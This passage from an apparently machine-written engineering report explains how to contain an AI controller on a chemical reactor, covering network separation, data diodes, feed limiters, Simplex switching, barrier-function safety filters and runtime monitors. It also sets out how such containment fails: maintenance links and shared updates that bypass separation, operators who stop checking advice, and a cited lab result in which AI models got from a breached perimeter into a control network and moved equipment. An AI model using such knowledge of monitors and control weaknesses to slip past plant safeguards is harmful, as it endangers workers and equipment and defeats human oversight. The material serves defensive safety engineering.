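The AI should also have its own computer, because it can do damage without making a bad recommendation. For example, if it shares a machine with the limiter and its log files fill the disk, the limiter may stop.

A separate physical computer gives the clearest protection. A *hypervisor*, software that divides one computer into several virtual ones, is cheaper. It can keep a crash in the AI from bringing down the other programs, though all of them stop if the hardware or the hypervisor fails. A *sandbox* restricts the files, devices and network connections a program can use, but the program still shares an operating system with other programs. In the reactor, a hypervisor or sandbox would be enough to separate the AI from a reporting tool. The limiter should stay on a level 1 controller and the trip on its own hardware. None of these arrangements stops the AI from sending a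 dangerous feed rate through a channel it is allowed to use.

### Networks

Engineers usually place a buffer network, or demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the plant and the business network. Traffic from either side ends there, so no office computer connects directly to a controller. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, released in January 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners, recommends that every connection start from inside the plant. The plant then sends its data out and does not have to accept incoming connections. CISA and its partners recommend the same arrangement for AI, so that it does not give attackers a permanent route into the plant.

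An ordinary outbound connection also carries replies back in, which an attacker may be able to exploit. A *data diode* is hardware that can carry data in only one direction, so a mistake in the settings cannot reverse it. The NCSC stresses that a diode guarantees only the direction of data flow. It will still pass on false readings. The NCSC also advises against fitting one diode in each direction and leaving software on the trusted side to process whatever arrives, since this recreates a two-way link.

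CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US government bodies, assumes that an attacker has already got in. Under *zero trust*, nobody gains access merely by being inside the network, and the system keeps checking each user's identity and circumstances. The guide describes dividing the network as one of the most effective controls because it limits the *blast radius*, everything that one failure can damage before someone stops it. It also warns that division alone is "not foolproof", because people bridge air gaps (the physical breaks between networks), misconfigure virtual networks and write access rules that are too generous. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports an October laboratory result from the consulting firm Booz Allen in which AI models got from a breached perimeter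 into an industrial control network and moved physical equipment, which is good evidence that a network boundary alone is not enough.

The guide therefore recommends finer divisions inside the plant, including separating control systems from safety systems and setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller. The reactor's AI could be allowed only to read the flow and two temperatures and to write one setpoint.

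However, the guide rejects copying office security unchanged. Many old controllers cannot check who is sending a command, and a security tool that blocks an operator in an emergency creates a new hazard. The guide suggests putting protections around these controllers and keeping emergency accounts that staff can use when normal access fails. It generally prefers digital signatures to full encryption, because an expired certificate need not stop the plant if messages remain readable.

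### Accounts, updates and engineering tools

A shared password links two networks even if a good data diode separates them. The zero-trust guide advises against directly connecting office and plant account systems, since attackers have used stolen office credentials to get into plant systems. The AI needs its own account, which operators can disable without locking themselves out. The December guidance adds that logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and ordinary machines. AI agents that hold credentials for live software need the same treatment.

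CISA suggests using a staging server in the buffer network to download security software updates and pass them inward, so that plant computers never contact the vendor. New versions of the reactor's model could take the same route. Updates to the safety trip should take a different route, even if a technician has to carry a checked file to it by hand.

The tools that program a safety system are easy to forget because the system runs without them. Emerson puts engineering workstations in an "extended" safety system, outside the core that carries out the safety function. But someone at such a workstation could raise the trip's threshold from 180 °C to 220 °C, above the temperature that damages the vessel. According to guidelines published by ISA, these workstations should never connect to any network except the safety network. The people who maintain the AI therefore need a different computer.

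### Following one reading and one recommendation

Suppose the AI runs on the business network and only advises. At 14:00 the control system's thermometer reads 152 °C, and the historian stores the value. A diode carries a copy to a second historian in the buffer network, as the NCSC recommends. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university course notes, describes the same route. The AI queries the copy and recommends 107 litres an hour. An operator reads the number on an office screen, walks to the control room and types it in.

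| Boundary | What it permits | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety zone to control zone | The trip's own temperature reading and status | Any command to the trip |
| Control zone to buffer network, through the diode | A copy of the 152 °C reading | All traffic back to the plant |
| Buffer network to business network | The AI's query, after it has logged in, and the answer | Requests to plant equipment |
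| Office screen to control room | Whatever number the operator decides to use | Nothing, unless the operator checks it |
| Control room to flow controller, through the limiter | Rates up to 110 litres an hour | A request for 150, or a typing error of 1,070 |

If deposits have cut the jacket's capacity to 105 litres an hour, a value of 107 litres an hour is too high. It still passes every boundary, because the message comes from the right source in the right form and the number is below the limiter's maximum. Only the operator's judgement or the trip can then prevent an accident.

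An AI on site could send the setpoint directly through a gateway. The NCSC recommends checking messages against a schema, which defines their allowed structure and values, and rejecting any that don't match. The reactor's gateway would accept a single number for a single setpoint and reject a new program for the flow controller. Some filters can also distinguish commands that read a value from commands that change one. If the traffic is encrypted, the filter has to decrypt it first, and an attacker who took over the filter could alter the messages.

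### Three places to put the AI

| Design | What it contains | What can still get through | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only AI outside the plant network | Crashes, bad updates and attacks on the AI, none of which can reach the plant over the network | Bad advice that an operator follows | Diode and duplicate historian, operators' time, slower adjustments |
| AI on site with a narrow write channel | Attempts to reprogram equipment or change any other setting | A permitted feed rate at the wrong moment | Server, gateway, verification of the limiter, staff to maintain the AI |
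| AI embedded in a controller or supplied through a vendor's cloud | Little by itself, so safety depends on a separate limiter and trip | Faults in shared hardware or updates, and attacks or delays on the vendor's link | Low installation cost, but dependence on the vendor and more work to prove independence |

The read-only design provides the most containment, but the AI's output takes longer to reach the plant. If operators enter a new rate every four hours, a rate chosen on a cold night can still be in use on a warm morning, which is the "held too long" hazard from the STPA table. Operators can avoid this by choosing a rate that will stay safe until the next entry, but the plant then loses part of the 10 per cent gain that the limiter would allow. Process data also leaves the site, and CISA and its partners warn that it can reveal how a company works.

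A narrow write channel lets the AI make adjustments every minute, but it also makes the AI part of the control system. The NCSC says that monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over plant equipment, so an owner who gives the AI a write channel can no longer treat it as an analytics tool. Each new version of the AI needs the same engineering and safety review as a change to the flow controller.

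Embedded and cloud AI have different weaknesses. A model inside a controller can respond quickly and may need no outside connection, but it can share a processor, a power supply and updates with the control program it is meant to improve. A cloud model runs on computers separate from the plant's, but it needs an internet connection, and the vendor may change the model without the owner's engineers testing the change. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that also needs an internet connection. The December guidance suggests asking vendors whether the product can run on site, where its models are hosted and whether the operator can switch the AI features off.

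Owners can test their dependence on a vendor by disconnecting the vendor's link during a planned exercise and checking that the reactor stays under control. The NCSC recommends testing this regularly as part of an isolation plan. It is better to discover a dependence during an exercise than during an attack, when a hurried disconnection can itself disrupt a critical process, according to CISA's zero-trust guide.

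For the reactor, the on-site design seems best if frequent adjustments earn enough to pay for the extra verification. If they don't, the read-only design is safer and probably cheaper over the life of the plant. Embedded AI makes more sense for machines that have to react faster than a network allows, and a large, slow vessel doesn't need to.

### How separation fails

Plants often lose their separation after the design is finished, through small changes that each look sensible. For example, when the trip's thermometer breaks, an electrician may split the signal from the control system's thermometer to supply both, intending to fit a new one later. To find such a connection, a technician can shut the reactor down and feed an artificial 150 °C signal into the control system's input and a 181 °C signal into the trip's. The trip should close its valve, and changing one signal should not affect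 the other reading. This test would not detect two thermometers in the same pocket of the vessel wall, where one layer of deposit could slow them both, so engineers have to check for that on the vessel itself.

A maintenance link can bypass the buffer network. In an NCSC example, a contractor who connects to a flat network (one without internal divisions) to service one piece of equipment can also reach every other device. CISA describes giving vendors access only during specified maintenance periods, through one hardened computer in the buffer network. During a shutdown, security staff can log in with the AI contractor's account and try to reach the limiter and the trip's workstation. Both attempts should fail, and the login itself should fail outside the agreed period. A few manual attempts are safer than an automatic scan, which can knock old equipment offline.

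Updates can link machines that have no other connection. If the AI server, the limiter and the trip's workstation all take security software from one server, a faulty release can disable all three at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A simple way to test for a shared channel is to send a harmless file with a distinctive name through the AI's update channel and look for it on the other machines. If it appears on the limiter, for example, the limiter shares that channel. Staff should also compare the software installed on each machine, because separate channels can deliver the same faulty component. Installing updates on different days gives staff time to notice a fault before it spreads, although an urgent security fix may not be able to wait.

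The operator is the hardest part of the boundary to test. If operators stop checking the advice, a read-only AI effectively controls the feed. Trainers can test for this on a simulator by having the AI recommend 108 litres an hour when the simulated jacket can handle only 105, while the screen shows the vessel temperature rising. Operators who know they are being tested will be unusually alert, so the bad recommendation should come among dozens of routine ones. Plant records provide a second check. Operators who have accepted every recommendation for six months, each within a few seconds, are probably not checking the advice.

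## Limiting what the AI can command

Engineers limit the AI's commands as well as the channels that carry them, because a message can pass every gateway in the plant and still contain a dangerous value. The simplest limit is a fixed maximum. More complex limits let the AI use more of the *safe envelope*, the range of states or commands within which engineers know the equipment is safe, but they require more sensors and a better model of the plant.

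### Fixed and moving limits

The reactor's limiter rejects any feed rate above 110 litres an hour. It sets no minimum, because a closed feed is safe. If the AI also controlled the cooling water, the water flow would need both a minimum and a maximum, since too little water would let the vessel overheat and too much would cool it so far that unreacted ingredient could build up.

A limit on the rate of change prevents sudden jumps. If the limiter lets the feed rise by at most 2 litres an hour each minute, the AI needs five minutes to go from 100 to 110, which gives operators and other controllers time to react. The limiter still lets reductions through at once. Neither limit stops the AI from slowly raising the feed to 110 and keeping it there on a day when deposits have cut the jacket's capacity to 105.

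A limit that depends on the state of the plant can prevent this. The limiter could estimate the jacket's capacity from the cooling water's flow and its inlet and outlet temperatures, then set the feed limit 10 litres an hour below that capacity. The usual capacity of 120 gives the familiar limit of 110. When deposits reduce the capacity to 105, the limit falls to 95, and on a winter night with a capacity of 128 it rises to 118. If a reading is missing, the limiter should use 95, the lowest of these limits.

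*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a speed limit for a small wheeled rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. Software isolated from the neural network measured the distance to obstacles with LiDAR, a laser rangefinder, and lowered the limit as the rover got closer to them. The limit was 1.5 metres a second in the outermost distance zone and 1 metre a second in the next. In the closest zone, the rover had to stop until a person released it. The team set the zone boundaries by experiment and checked them by driving the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres a second.

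They then doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The limits slowed the rover in the bends, and it finished the 20-metre course without an emergency stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command followed within 100 milliseconds. These demonstrations didn't include a count of failures over many runs, so they can't show how reliable the limits are.

A feed limit that moves with the current temperature can still let the reactor overheat. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 warns that limiting an output according to the current input is usually unsuitable for equipment that responds slowly. The reactor responds slowly because the ingredient already in the vessel goes on reacting after the feed closes. A vessel at 178 °C may therefore pass 180 °C whatever the AI requests next, so the engineers also need a limit based on the temperature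 the vessel is expected to reach.

### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* pairs the AI with a simple backup controller that engineers can verify. A decision module checks the plant at regular intervals and puts one or the other in charge. Nesti and colleagues trace the design to earlier work on trying out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and upgrading them while the equipment ran. The switching rule is:

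*The AI keeps control only if every state the plant could reach before the next check is one from which the backup can recover.*

Recovering means returning the plant to normal operation without leaving the safe envelope. The rule depends on what the backup can do, so nobody has to predict a neural network's behaviour. The check can assume the worst command the limits allow.

In the reactor, the backup would close the feed and turn the cooling to full until the vessel had cooled, then hold 100 litres an hour as the old controller did. This resembles the trip, but the backup runs in the normal control system and acts earlier, so that the trip rarely has to. The engineers need three figures to decide when it must take over:

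- With the feed limits in place, the vessel can heat up by at most 2 °C a minute.
- Up to 1.5 minutes can pass before the backup's action takes effect, including the wait for the next check.
- The temperature then rises by up to another 6 °C while the remaining ingredient reacts.

The backup therefore has to take over at

180 − (2 × 1.5) − 6 = 171 °C.

In the worst case, a vessel at 171 °C reaches 174 °C before the backup takes effect and then peaks at 180 °C. That makes 171 °C the latest possible moment, and a cautious engineer would subtract a degree or two for thermometer error. The AI still has about 20 degrees to work in above the normal 150 °C, but it can no longer hold the vessel at 175 °C. Checking more often would gain little. Halving the delay would raise the threshold only to 172.5 °C, because most of the margin is there for the overshoot. (The trip needs a similar calculation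 for the 20 degrees between its own threshold and damage to the vessel.)

Most machines have more than one quantity to monitor. In their other experiment, Nesti and colleagues balanced a pendulum upright on a motor-driven arm. The system's state *x* consists of four numbers: the angles of the pendulum and the arm, and the speed at which each is changing. The team estimated the recoverable states as those where *x*ᵀ*Px*, which is 0 at perfect balance, is less than 1. They chose the matrix *P* to make this region as large as possible.

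A monitor checked this value every 2 milliseconds. It switched from a small neural network to the backup when the value reached 1, and switched back only when the value had fallen below 0.1. It also switched to the backup if the network's answer arrived late. In the demonstration, someone pushed the pendulum, which began to lose its balance under the network's control, and the backup restored its balance.

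The monitor checked only the present state, not the states reachable before the next check, so it did not strictly follow the Simplex rule. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting those states. They omitted the prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious, and they observed no failures caused by the omission.

One of the architectures in TR 5469 for systems that contain AI is a backup with a switching mechanism. In another, a supervisor, such as a limiter, confines the AI to safe commands. A third runs several models and combines their outputs, for example by majority vote. Voting would protect the reactor against an error peculiar to one model, but three models trained on the same winter records would probably all make errors in summer. TR 5469 therefore suggests varying the teams, training data, sensors and hardware.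 The architectures can be combined, but for the reactor the limiter and the backup seem better choices than voting, because engineers can verify them without knowing how the models err.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime safety layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. In this design, the models help interpret scenes and draft plans but do not directly control the machine. The proposal is a research agenda and leaves open how to prove that a model's description of a scene is accurate enough for the safety layer to use.

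### Safety filters

When Simplex intervenes, the AI loses control completely. A *safety filter* instead changes the AI's command as little as possible. It relies on a *barrier function*, written *h*, which measures the remaining margin and is zero at the edge of the safe envelope. At every step, the filter requires that

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) *h*(now).

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the remaining margin that the plant may use up in one step. If γ is below 1, some margin always remains, so a plant that starts inside the envelope stays inside. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

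choose the command *u* that minimises (*u* − *u*AI)², subject to *h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) *h*(now) and 0 ≤ *u* ≤ 110.

Here *u*AI is the feed rate that the AI requested. If the request meets the conditions, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter sends the nearest feed rate that meets them.

For the reactor, the margin is *h* = 180 − *T*, where *T* is the vessel's temperature in °C, and γ is 0.2 per minute. At 170 °C the margin is 10 degrees. A minute later it must be at least 8 degrees, so the temperature may rise by at most 2 °C. After ten minutes of the fastest permitted heating, the vessel would reach 178.9 °C.

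| Vessel temperature | Margin *h* | Permitted rise in the next minute, γ = 0.2 | Permitted rise in the next minute, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 °C | 30 °C | 6 °C | 3 °C |
| 160 °C | 20 °C | 4 °C | 2 °C |
| 165 °C | 15 °C | 3 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 170 °C | 10 °C | 2 °C | 1 °C |
| 175 °C | 5 °C | 1 °C | 0.5 °C |

The other limits already keep heating to 2 °C a minute, so with γ = 0.2 the filter has no effect until 170 °C, one degree before the backup takes over. With γ = 0.1 it is more useful because it starts to act at 160 °C. Suppose the cooling weakens while the vessel is at 165 °C. The AI requests a feed of 110 litres an hour, which would heat the vessel by 2 °C in the next minute. Cutting the feed by 1 litre an hour would reduce that rise by 0.1 °C. The permitted rise is 1.5 °C, so the filter lowers the request to 105 litres an hour. Simplex alone would have left the feed at 110 until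 171 °C and then closed it, possibly spoiling the batch.

This calculation assumes that a change in the feed affects the temperature within a minute, which can be badly wrong for a slow vessel. At 175 °C the filter permits a rise of 1 °C, but the ingredient already in the vessel could add 6 °C even with the feed closed. The engineers could instead measure the margin from the peak the vessel would reach if the backup took over now. At 170 °C that peak is 179 °C in the worst case, which leaves a margin of 1 °C instead of 10 °C. Another remedy, described in TR 5469, is to use the barrier as a signal to switch to a conventional controller, because a barrier does not itself steer the plant back towards safer conditions.

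Filters also take computing time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that for many machines the filter must solve a difficult optimisation problem in every control cycle, and that an answer in time is hard to guarantee. They also considered blending, which mixes the commands of the AI and the backup in changing proportions, but the two can work against each other and the mixture is hard to prove safe. They chose Simplex for their robot, which makes a decision every 50 milliseconds. A filter would be practical for the reactor, which has only one command and allows a minute to calculate it.

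### Cooling at Google and distillation at Yokkaichi

Two well-known industrial deployments gave an AI direct control within limits of this kind. At Google, machine learning first advised the operators who ran cooling in its data centres, as *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort. Two years later, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that the AI was controlling the cooling directly.

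Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions it had low confidence in and checked the rest against safety limits the operators had written. The data centre's control system then checked the chosen actions against its own limits. If the AI broke a limit, the plant automatically moved to a neutral state. Operators could return to conventional rules at any time.

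Google also limited the AI to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. Even so, according to Gamble and Gao, the reduction in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later. These figures compare the plants with their performance before AI control, so they can't show how much a better conventional controller would have saved.

Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The newsletter article *Energy-Efficient Cooling* describes its later work with Trane Technologies on a model that learned to control the chillers of other large buildings. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the double-digit savings reported for such systems are not always comparable and may be of little use in predicting savings at another operator's site. Google's 2016 figure is still the industry's best-known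 benchmark.

The other deployment is much closer to the reactor. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, then owned by JSR, operators adjusted two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which conventional controllers had not managed. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, an AI trained by reinforcement learning set the valves itself, running for 840 hours according to Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that supplied it.

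The AI learned on a simulator, and engineers checked it against past and live plant data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators then entered its recommendations by hand for six months. When the AI took direct control, rule-based limits restricted its commands, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (devices that block unsafe operations) stayed active. Operators could stop the AI and return to normal control. Plant staff in Yokogawa's *“A world's first” is now routine* say several operators telephoned during the trial to ask whether to stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

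ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the system had by then run for almost a year, through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C, and had used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. At Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, an ENEOS manager said the system had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems. He described the design principle as "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

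Nearly all this evidence comes from the suppliers and users of these systems, and Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 account. Yokogawa has also been inconsistent about whether the same model stayed in use. In 2023 it said that the model had, even after changes to the plant, and gave this as a sign of robustness, but its later account describes a new and more stable version that started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. It is therefore unclear how much change a single model handled. The published accounts also give no count of how often the limits or interlocks had to act. The deployments are good evidence that an AI can save energy for years while working within limits, but little evidence of how many accidents the limits prevented.

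### When the model of the plant is wrong

The threshold of 171 °C is only as accurate as the figures used to calculate it. If the delay were really 3 minutes, the backup would have to take over at 168 °C. The October 2026 experiments by Jäger and colleagues give an idea of how large such errors can be. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path, as it would on a pavement. They calculated in advance the states from which each of two backup controllers could recover. One backup was slower but could recover from more states than the other. While the robot drove, the decision module predicted its position a short time ahead and switched if neither backup could recover from there.

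In an idealised simulation, the team reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. Looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 metres of the path in all 4,000 runs. But this simulation used the same equations as the safety calculation. The team then ran a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and after that tested the real robot with injected faults.

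| How far ahead the module looked | Largest deviation on a circular track, realistic simulation | Largest deviation on circular tracks, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Only the 15-step prediction kept the real robot within 1 metre in every configuration. With 10 steps, each backup was safe on its own, but the robot exceeded the limit three times when the module could switch between them. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, which fits within the 50-millisecond cycle. In a final test on an urban track, a neural network drove with a 12-step prediction and strayed at most 0.41 metres, but the test had only three runs.

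The proof was correct for its equations, but they left out slipping wheels and slow motors. Looking further ahead, by a distance chosen through trial and error, compensates for this, and Jäger and colleagues would like to include these effects in the calculation. The reactor's engineers can measure the heating rate, delay and overshoot on the real vessel, starting with a low feed rate, and repeat the measurements after each change to the equipment. Between tests, they can compare the predicted temperature with the measured one and lower the threshold if the gap grows. They can't measure every combination of conditions, so the choice of margin still depends partly on judgement.

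### Rapid switching

If the backup returned control at 170.9 °C, the AI might push the temperature straight back to 171 °C. Control would then alternate between them every few minutes, wearing out the valve and perhaps upsetting the reaction. Filters have a similar problem, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off.

The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, using a different threshold for handing control back. The pendulum's thresholds of 1 and 0.1 are an example. The reactor's backup could take over at 171 °C and return control at 160 °C, and the feed could then rise gradually under the rate limit. In Jäger's realistic simulation, the exact hand-back threshold made no systematic difference, but the safe region was symmetrical and the robot returned well inside it, so a plant should not count on the same result.

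Hysteresis makes switching less frequent but does not fix its cause. An AI that misjudges the deposits will heat the vessel to 171 °C again an hour later. It therefore makes sense to count the takeovers and to leave the backup in charge after, say, the second one in a day until an engineer has found the cause.

### Limits that leave the AI nothing to do

Every uncertainty adds to the margin. If the reactor's engineers allowed for a 3-minute delay, a 12 °C overshoot and a 5 °C thermometer error, the backup would have to take over at 157 °C. Ordinary fluctuations around 150 °C would then often remove the AI from control, and the plant would mostly run on the old controller while still paying for the AI. Engineers can detect this simply by recording how often the limits change the AI's request.

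Nesti and colleagues faced the same trade-off with their rover. The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, so they shrank the safety zones at the sides to avoid constant false stops. They considered this acceptable partly because the neural network could not request more than 1 metre a second. That is a weak argument for a safety limit because it relies on the component the limit is supposed to contain.

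*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) tested a way to loosen the limits on a self-driving car without losing the safety guarantee. It builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which uses a LiDAR-based detector that provably finds obstacles of a given height within a given distance, and brakes to a full stop if the car's AI has missed one. But Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may also stop for an obstacle in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the AI's lane detection, so the car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane.

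The team made the AI unable to detect a stationary obstacle and simulated each design 10 times for each obstacle position.

| Design | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No design hit the obstacle in the next lane. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, neither safety design completed the route, because a run ended when the car stopped. In a separate simulation, the safety layer gave the AI's planner information about the missed obstacle so that it could replan, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. The driving model in the main experiment could not accept such information, so the team has not yet tested both improvements in one car.

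### When the measurements are wrong

If a safety layer uses the AI's output, the AI's errors can reach the safety layer too. Bansal and colleagues allow it to use output only from AI functions that are independent of the function it protects. Lane detection qualifies because it neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. The safety layer may not use an earlier processing step that the AI's obstacle detector also relies on, because one fault there could cause errors in both.

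Their proof covers the case in which obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. If both fail, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex. Suppose, for illustration, that each fault has a 50 per cent chance of passing along each link to the next component. The chance of a system failure is then 75 per cent with the AI alone, 50 per cent with Perception Simplex and 62.5 per cent with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues reply that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails, and that a car which cannot detect its lane is in danger anyway. This is true, but Perception Simplex would still have braked for the obstacle. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the two detectors fail together, for instance in heavy rain, which the experiments did not measure.

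The reactor's limiter should not use the AI's estimate of the deposits in the jacket. The AI chooses its feed rate from the same estimate, so one error would raise both the request and the limit. The decision module should also compare the AI's temperature reading with the one the trip sends out, and use whichever is higher. Statistical monitors can catch some of the remaining errors. The proofs behind Simplex generally assume correct measurements, and Bansal and colleagues explicitly assume working sensors.

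### When no state is recoverable

The 6 °C allowance for overshoot is enough only if the vessel contains little unreacted ingredient. Suppose a cold start has left an hour's feed unreacted at 140 °C. That is far below 171 °C, so a check on temperature alone would leave the AI in charge. Once the reaction starts, even closing the feed and cooling fully may not keep the vessel below 180 °C. In that case, no command would satisfy the filter, and the backup could not recover.

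The remedy is to keep the plant out of such states. This is one reason to give the AI no control of the feed during startup. In normal operation, the decision module can estimate how much of the ingredient is unreacted by comparing the amount the pump has delivered with the heat the reaction has given off. It should hand over to the backup before the unreacted amount exceeds what the 6 °C allows for. Bansal's proof similarly requires that the car start in a state where a safe action exists, and that each safe action lead to another such state. The safe action is braking, and the proof assumes that all obstacles stand still, so it does not cover a lorry coming up behind.

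Part of the problem is unsolved for more complicated equipment. Jäger and colleagues describe constructing barrier functions for nonlinear systems with limited commands as an open problem. A filter that looks only one step ahead can steer a machine into a state where no permitted command is safe. If the reactor's engineers could not find a large enough set of recoverable states, a better switching rule would not help, and they would have to change the plant, perhaps by fitting a smaller feed pump or a tank of cold liquid to quench the reaction.

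## Detecting failure in time and falling back

The feed limits work even if no one notices that the reactor's AI has made a mistake, but they let some errors through, such as a feed rate that is below a fixed limit but too high for a fouled jacket. A *monitor*, a component that checks the AI's inputs, outputs or effects while it runs, can catch some of these errors. It helps only if it raises the alarm early enough and a safe *fallback* can take over from the AI.

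### What a monitor can check

An input monitor checks for data unlike the AI's training data. The simplest kind sets a permitted range for each sensor. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 warns that simple ranges are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, particularly when there are many inputs. For example, the training records for the reactor's AI might include warm cooling water and high feed rates, but never both at once. A better monitor checks combinations of readings and how they change over time.

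An output monitor compares the AI's request with a known boundary or with the output of another model, such as the old controller. Other monitors estimate how uncertain the AI's output is. For example, engineers can train several copies of the model separately and treat a wide spread in their outputs as a warning. Many networks also produce a confidence score, but according to TR 5469, it needs careful calibration before anyone can read it as a probability.

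A monitor can also use a physical model, which is a set of equations describing the plant. For the reactor, the equations would predict the vessel's temperature from the feed and the cooling, and the monitor would raise an alarm if the measured temperature moved too far from the prediction. This check doesn't depend on how the AI works.

Drift monitors work over days or weeks. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) explains that they accumulate evidence of a lasting change instead of reacting to single errors. If a vessel runs 0.3 °C warmer than predicted for an hour, that means very little, but if it does so every day for three weeks, deposits are probably building up.

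| What the monitor checks | What it catches in the reactor | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new sensor with a different bias, weather outside the training records | Errors on familiar inputs |
| Outputs | A request for 150 litres an hour, a sudden jump | A plausible request at the wrong moment |
| Uncertainty | Conditions on which copies of the model disagree | Errors that every copy makes, for instance because all of them learned from winter records |
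| Agreement with a physical model | Failing cooling, a stuck thermometer, ingredient that has stopped reacting | Faults smaller than the equations' own error |
| Drift | Deposits, ageing sensors, a gradual change in the ingredient | Sudden errors |

Drift is hard to detect when it changes the right answer but leaves the inputs looking the same. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, injected artificial drift into seven real datasets and tested 14 detectors. A detector that checked only the inputs ranked first on every dataset when the team suddenly reordered the input features, but about 13th when the team changed some of the correct answers instead. Most detectors had more trouble with gradual changes than with abrupt ones. The benchmark left out changes that progress continuously, such as the buildup of deposits.

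Detectors that track the model's errors coped better with changed answers, but they need the right answer, which the benchmark supplied immediately and a chemical plant often can't. Many plants use *soft sensors*, software that estimates quantities such as product quality between laboratory tests. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) notes that these estimates can drift after maintenance or a change of raw material, and that new samples, analysis and retraining may take hours or days. In the meantime, it proposes using a layer that reads shift logs and maintenance records and corrects the estimate by a limited amount. If the records are unclear, the layer reduces its correction or returns to the original model.

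### How well monitors perform

Most published tests of industrial monitors use simulated plants. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 detectors on a standard simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real liquid-sodium test loop, with attack-like disturbances added to both datasets. Each detector could raise false alarms on at most 0.1 per cent of normal readings, or about three a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds. The table shows the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged.

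| Disturbance | Statistical methods, simulator | Neural networks, simulator | Statistical methods, real loop | Neural networks, real loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Small setpoint changes that imitate an operator | 100% | 1% | 100% | 12% |
| Related readings shifted together | 100% | 41% | 100% | 2% |
| Artificial oscillation in the flow | 100% | 34% | 6% | 1% |
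| Old readings replayed as live ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A low percentage doesn't always mean that a disturbance would go unnoticed, since a few flagged readings may be enough to reveal it. But the simulator results were a poor guide to the real loop. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026) found the same with ordinary process faults. It covered 30 methods and two pilot plants, and average scores were far below those usually published for the simulator. One obstacle to realistic testing is that companies rarely release real data. *NoBOOM* has begun to fill the gap with labelled recordings from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

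One of Blakely's detectors, which looked for sudden changes, rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one because healthy readings always contain some noise. It could miss a reactor thermometer stuck at 150 °C for the same reason. Detectors that compared the level of the readings found the frozen sensors easily, so a plant needs monitors that measure different things.

Blakely's disturbances did not include mistakes by an AI controller. In the real recording, 96 per cent of the segments showed steady running, with no startups or shutdowns. Blakely expects neural networks to do better in plants that change state often. An AI that adjusts the feed every minute would make the reactor somewhat less steady, so the reactor's owner should test any monitor on the plant's own records before relying on it.

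There seems to be less evidence from industry on monitors that check the AI itself. The most useful recent test comes from aviation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The network made an error on about 20 per cent of 2,212 synthetic test images. The percentages below are derived from the paper's results.

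| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
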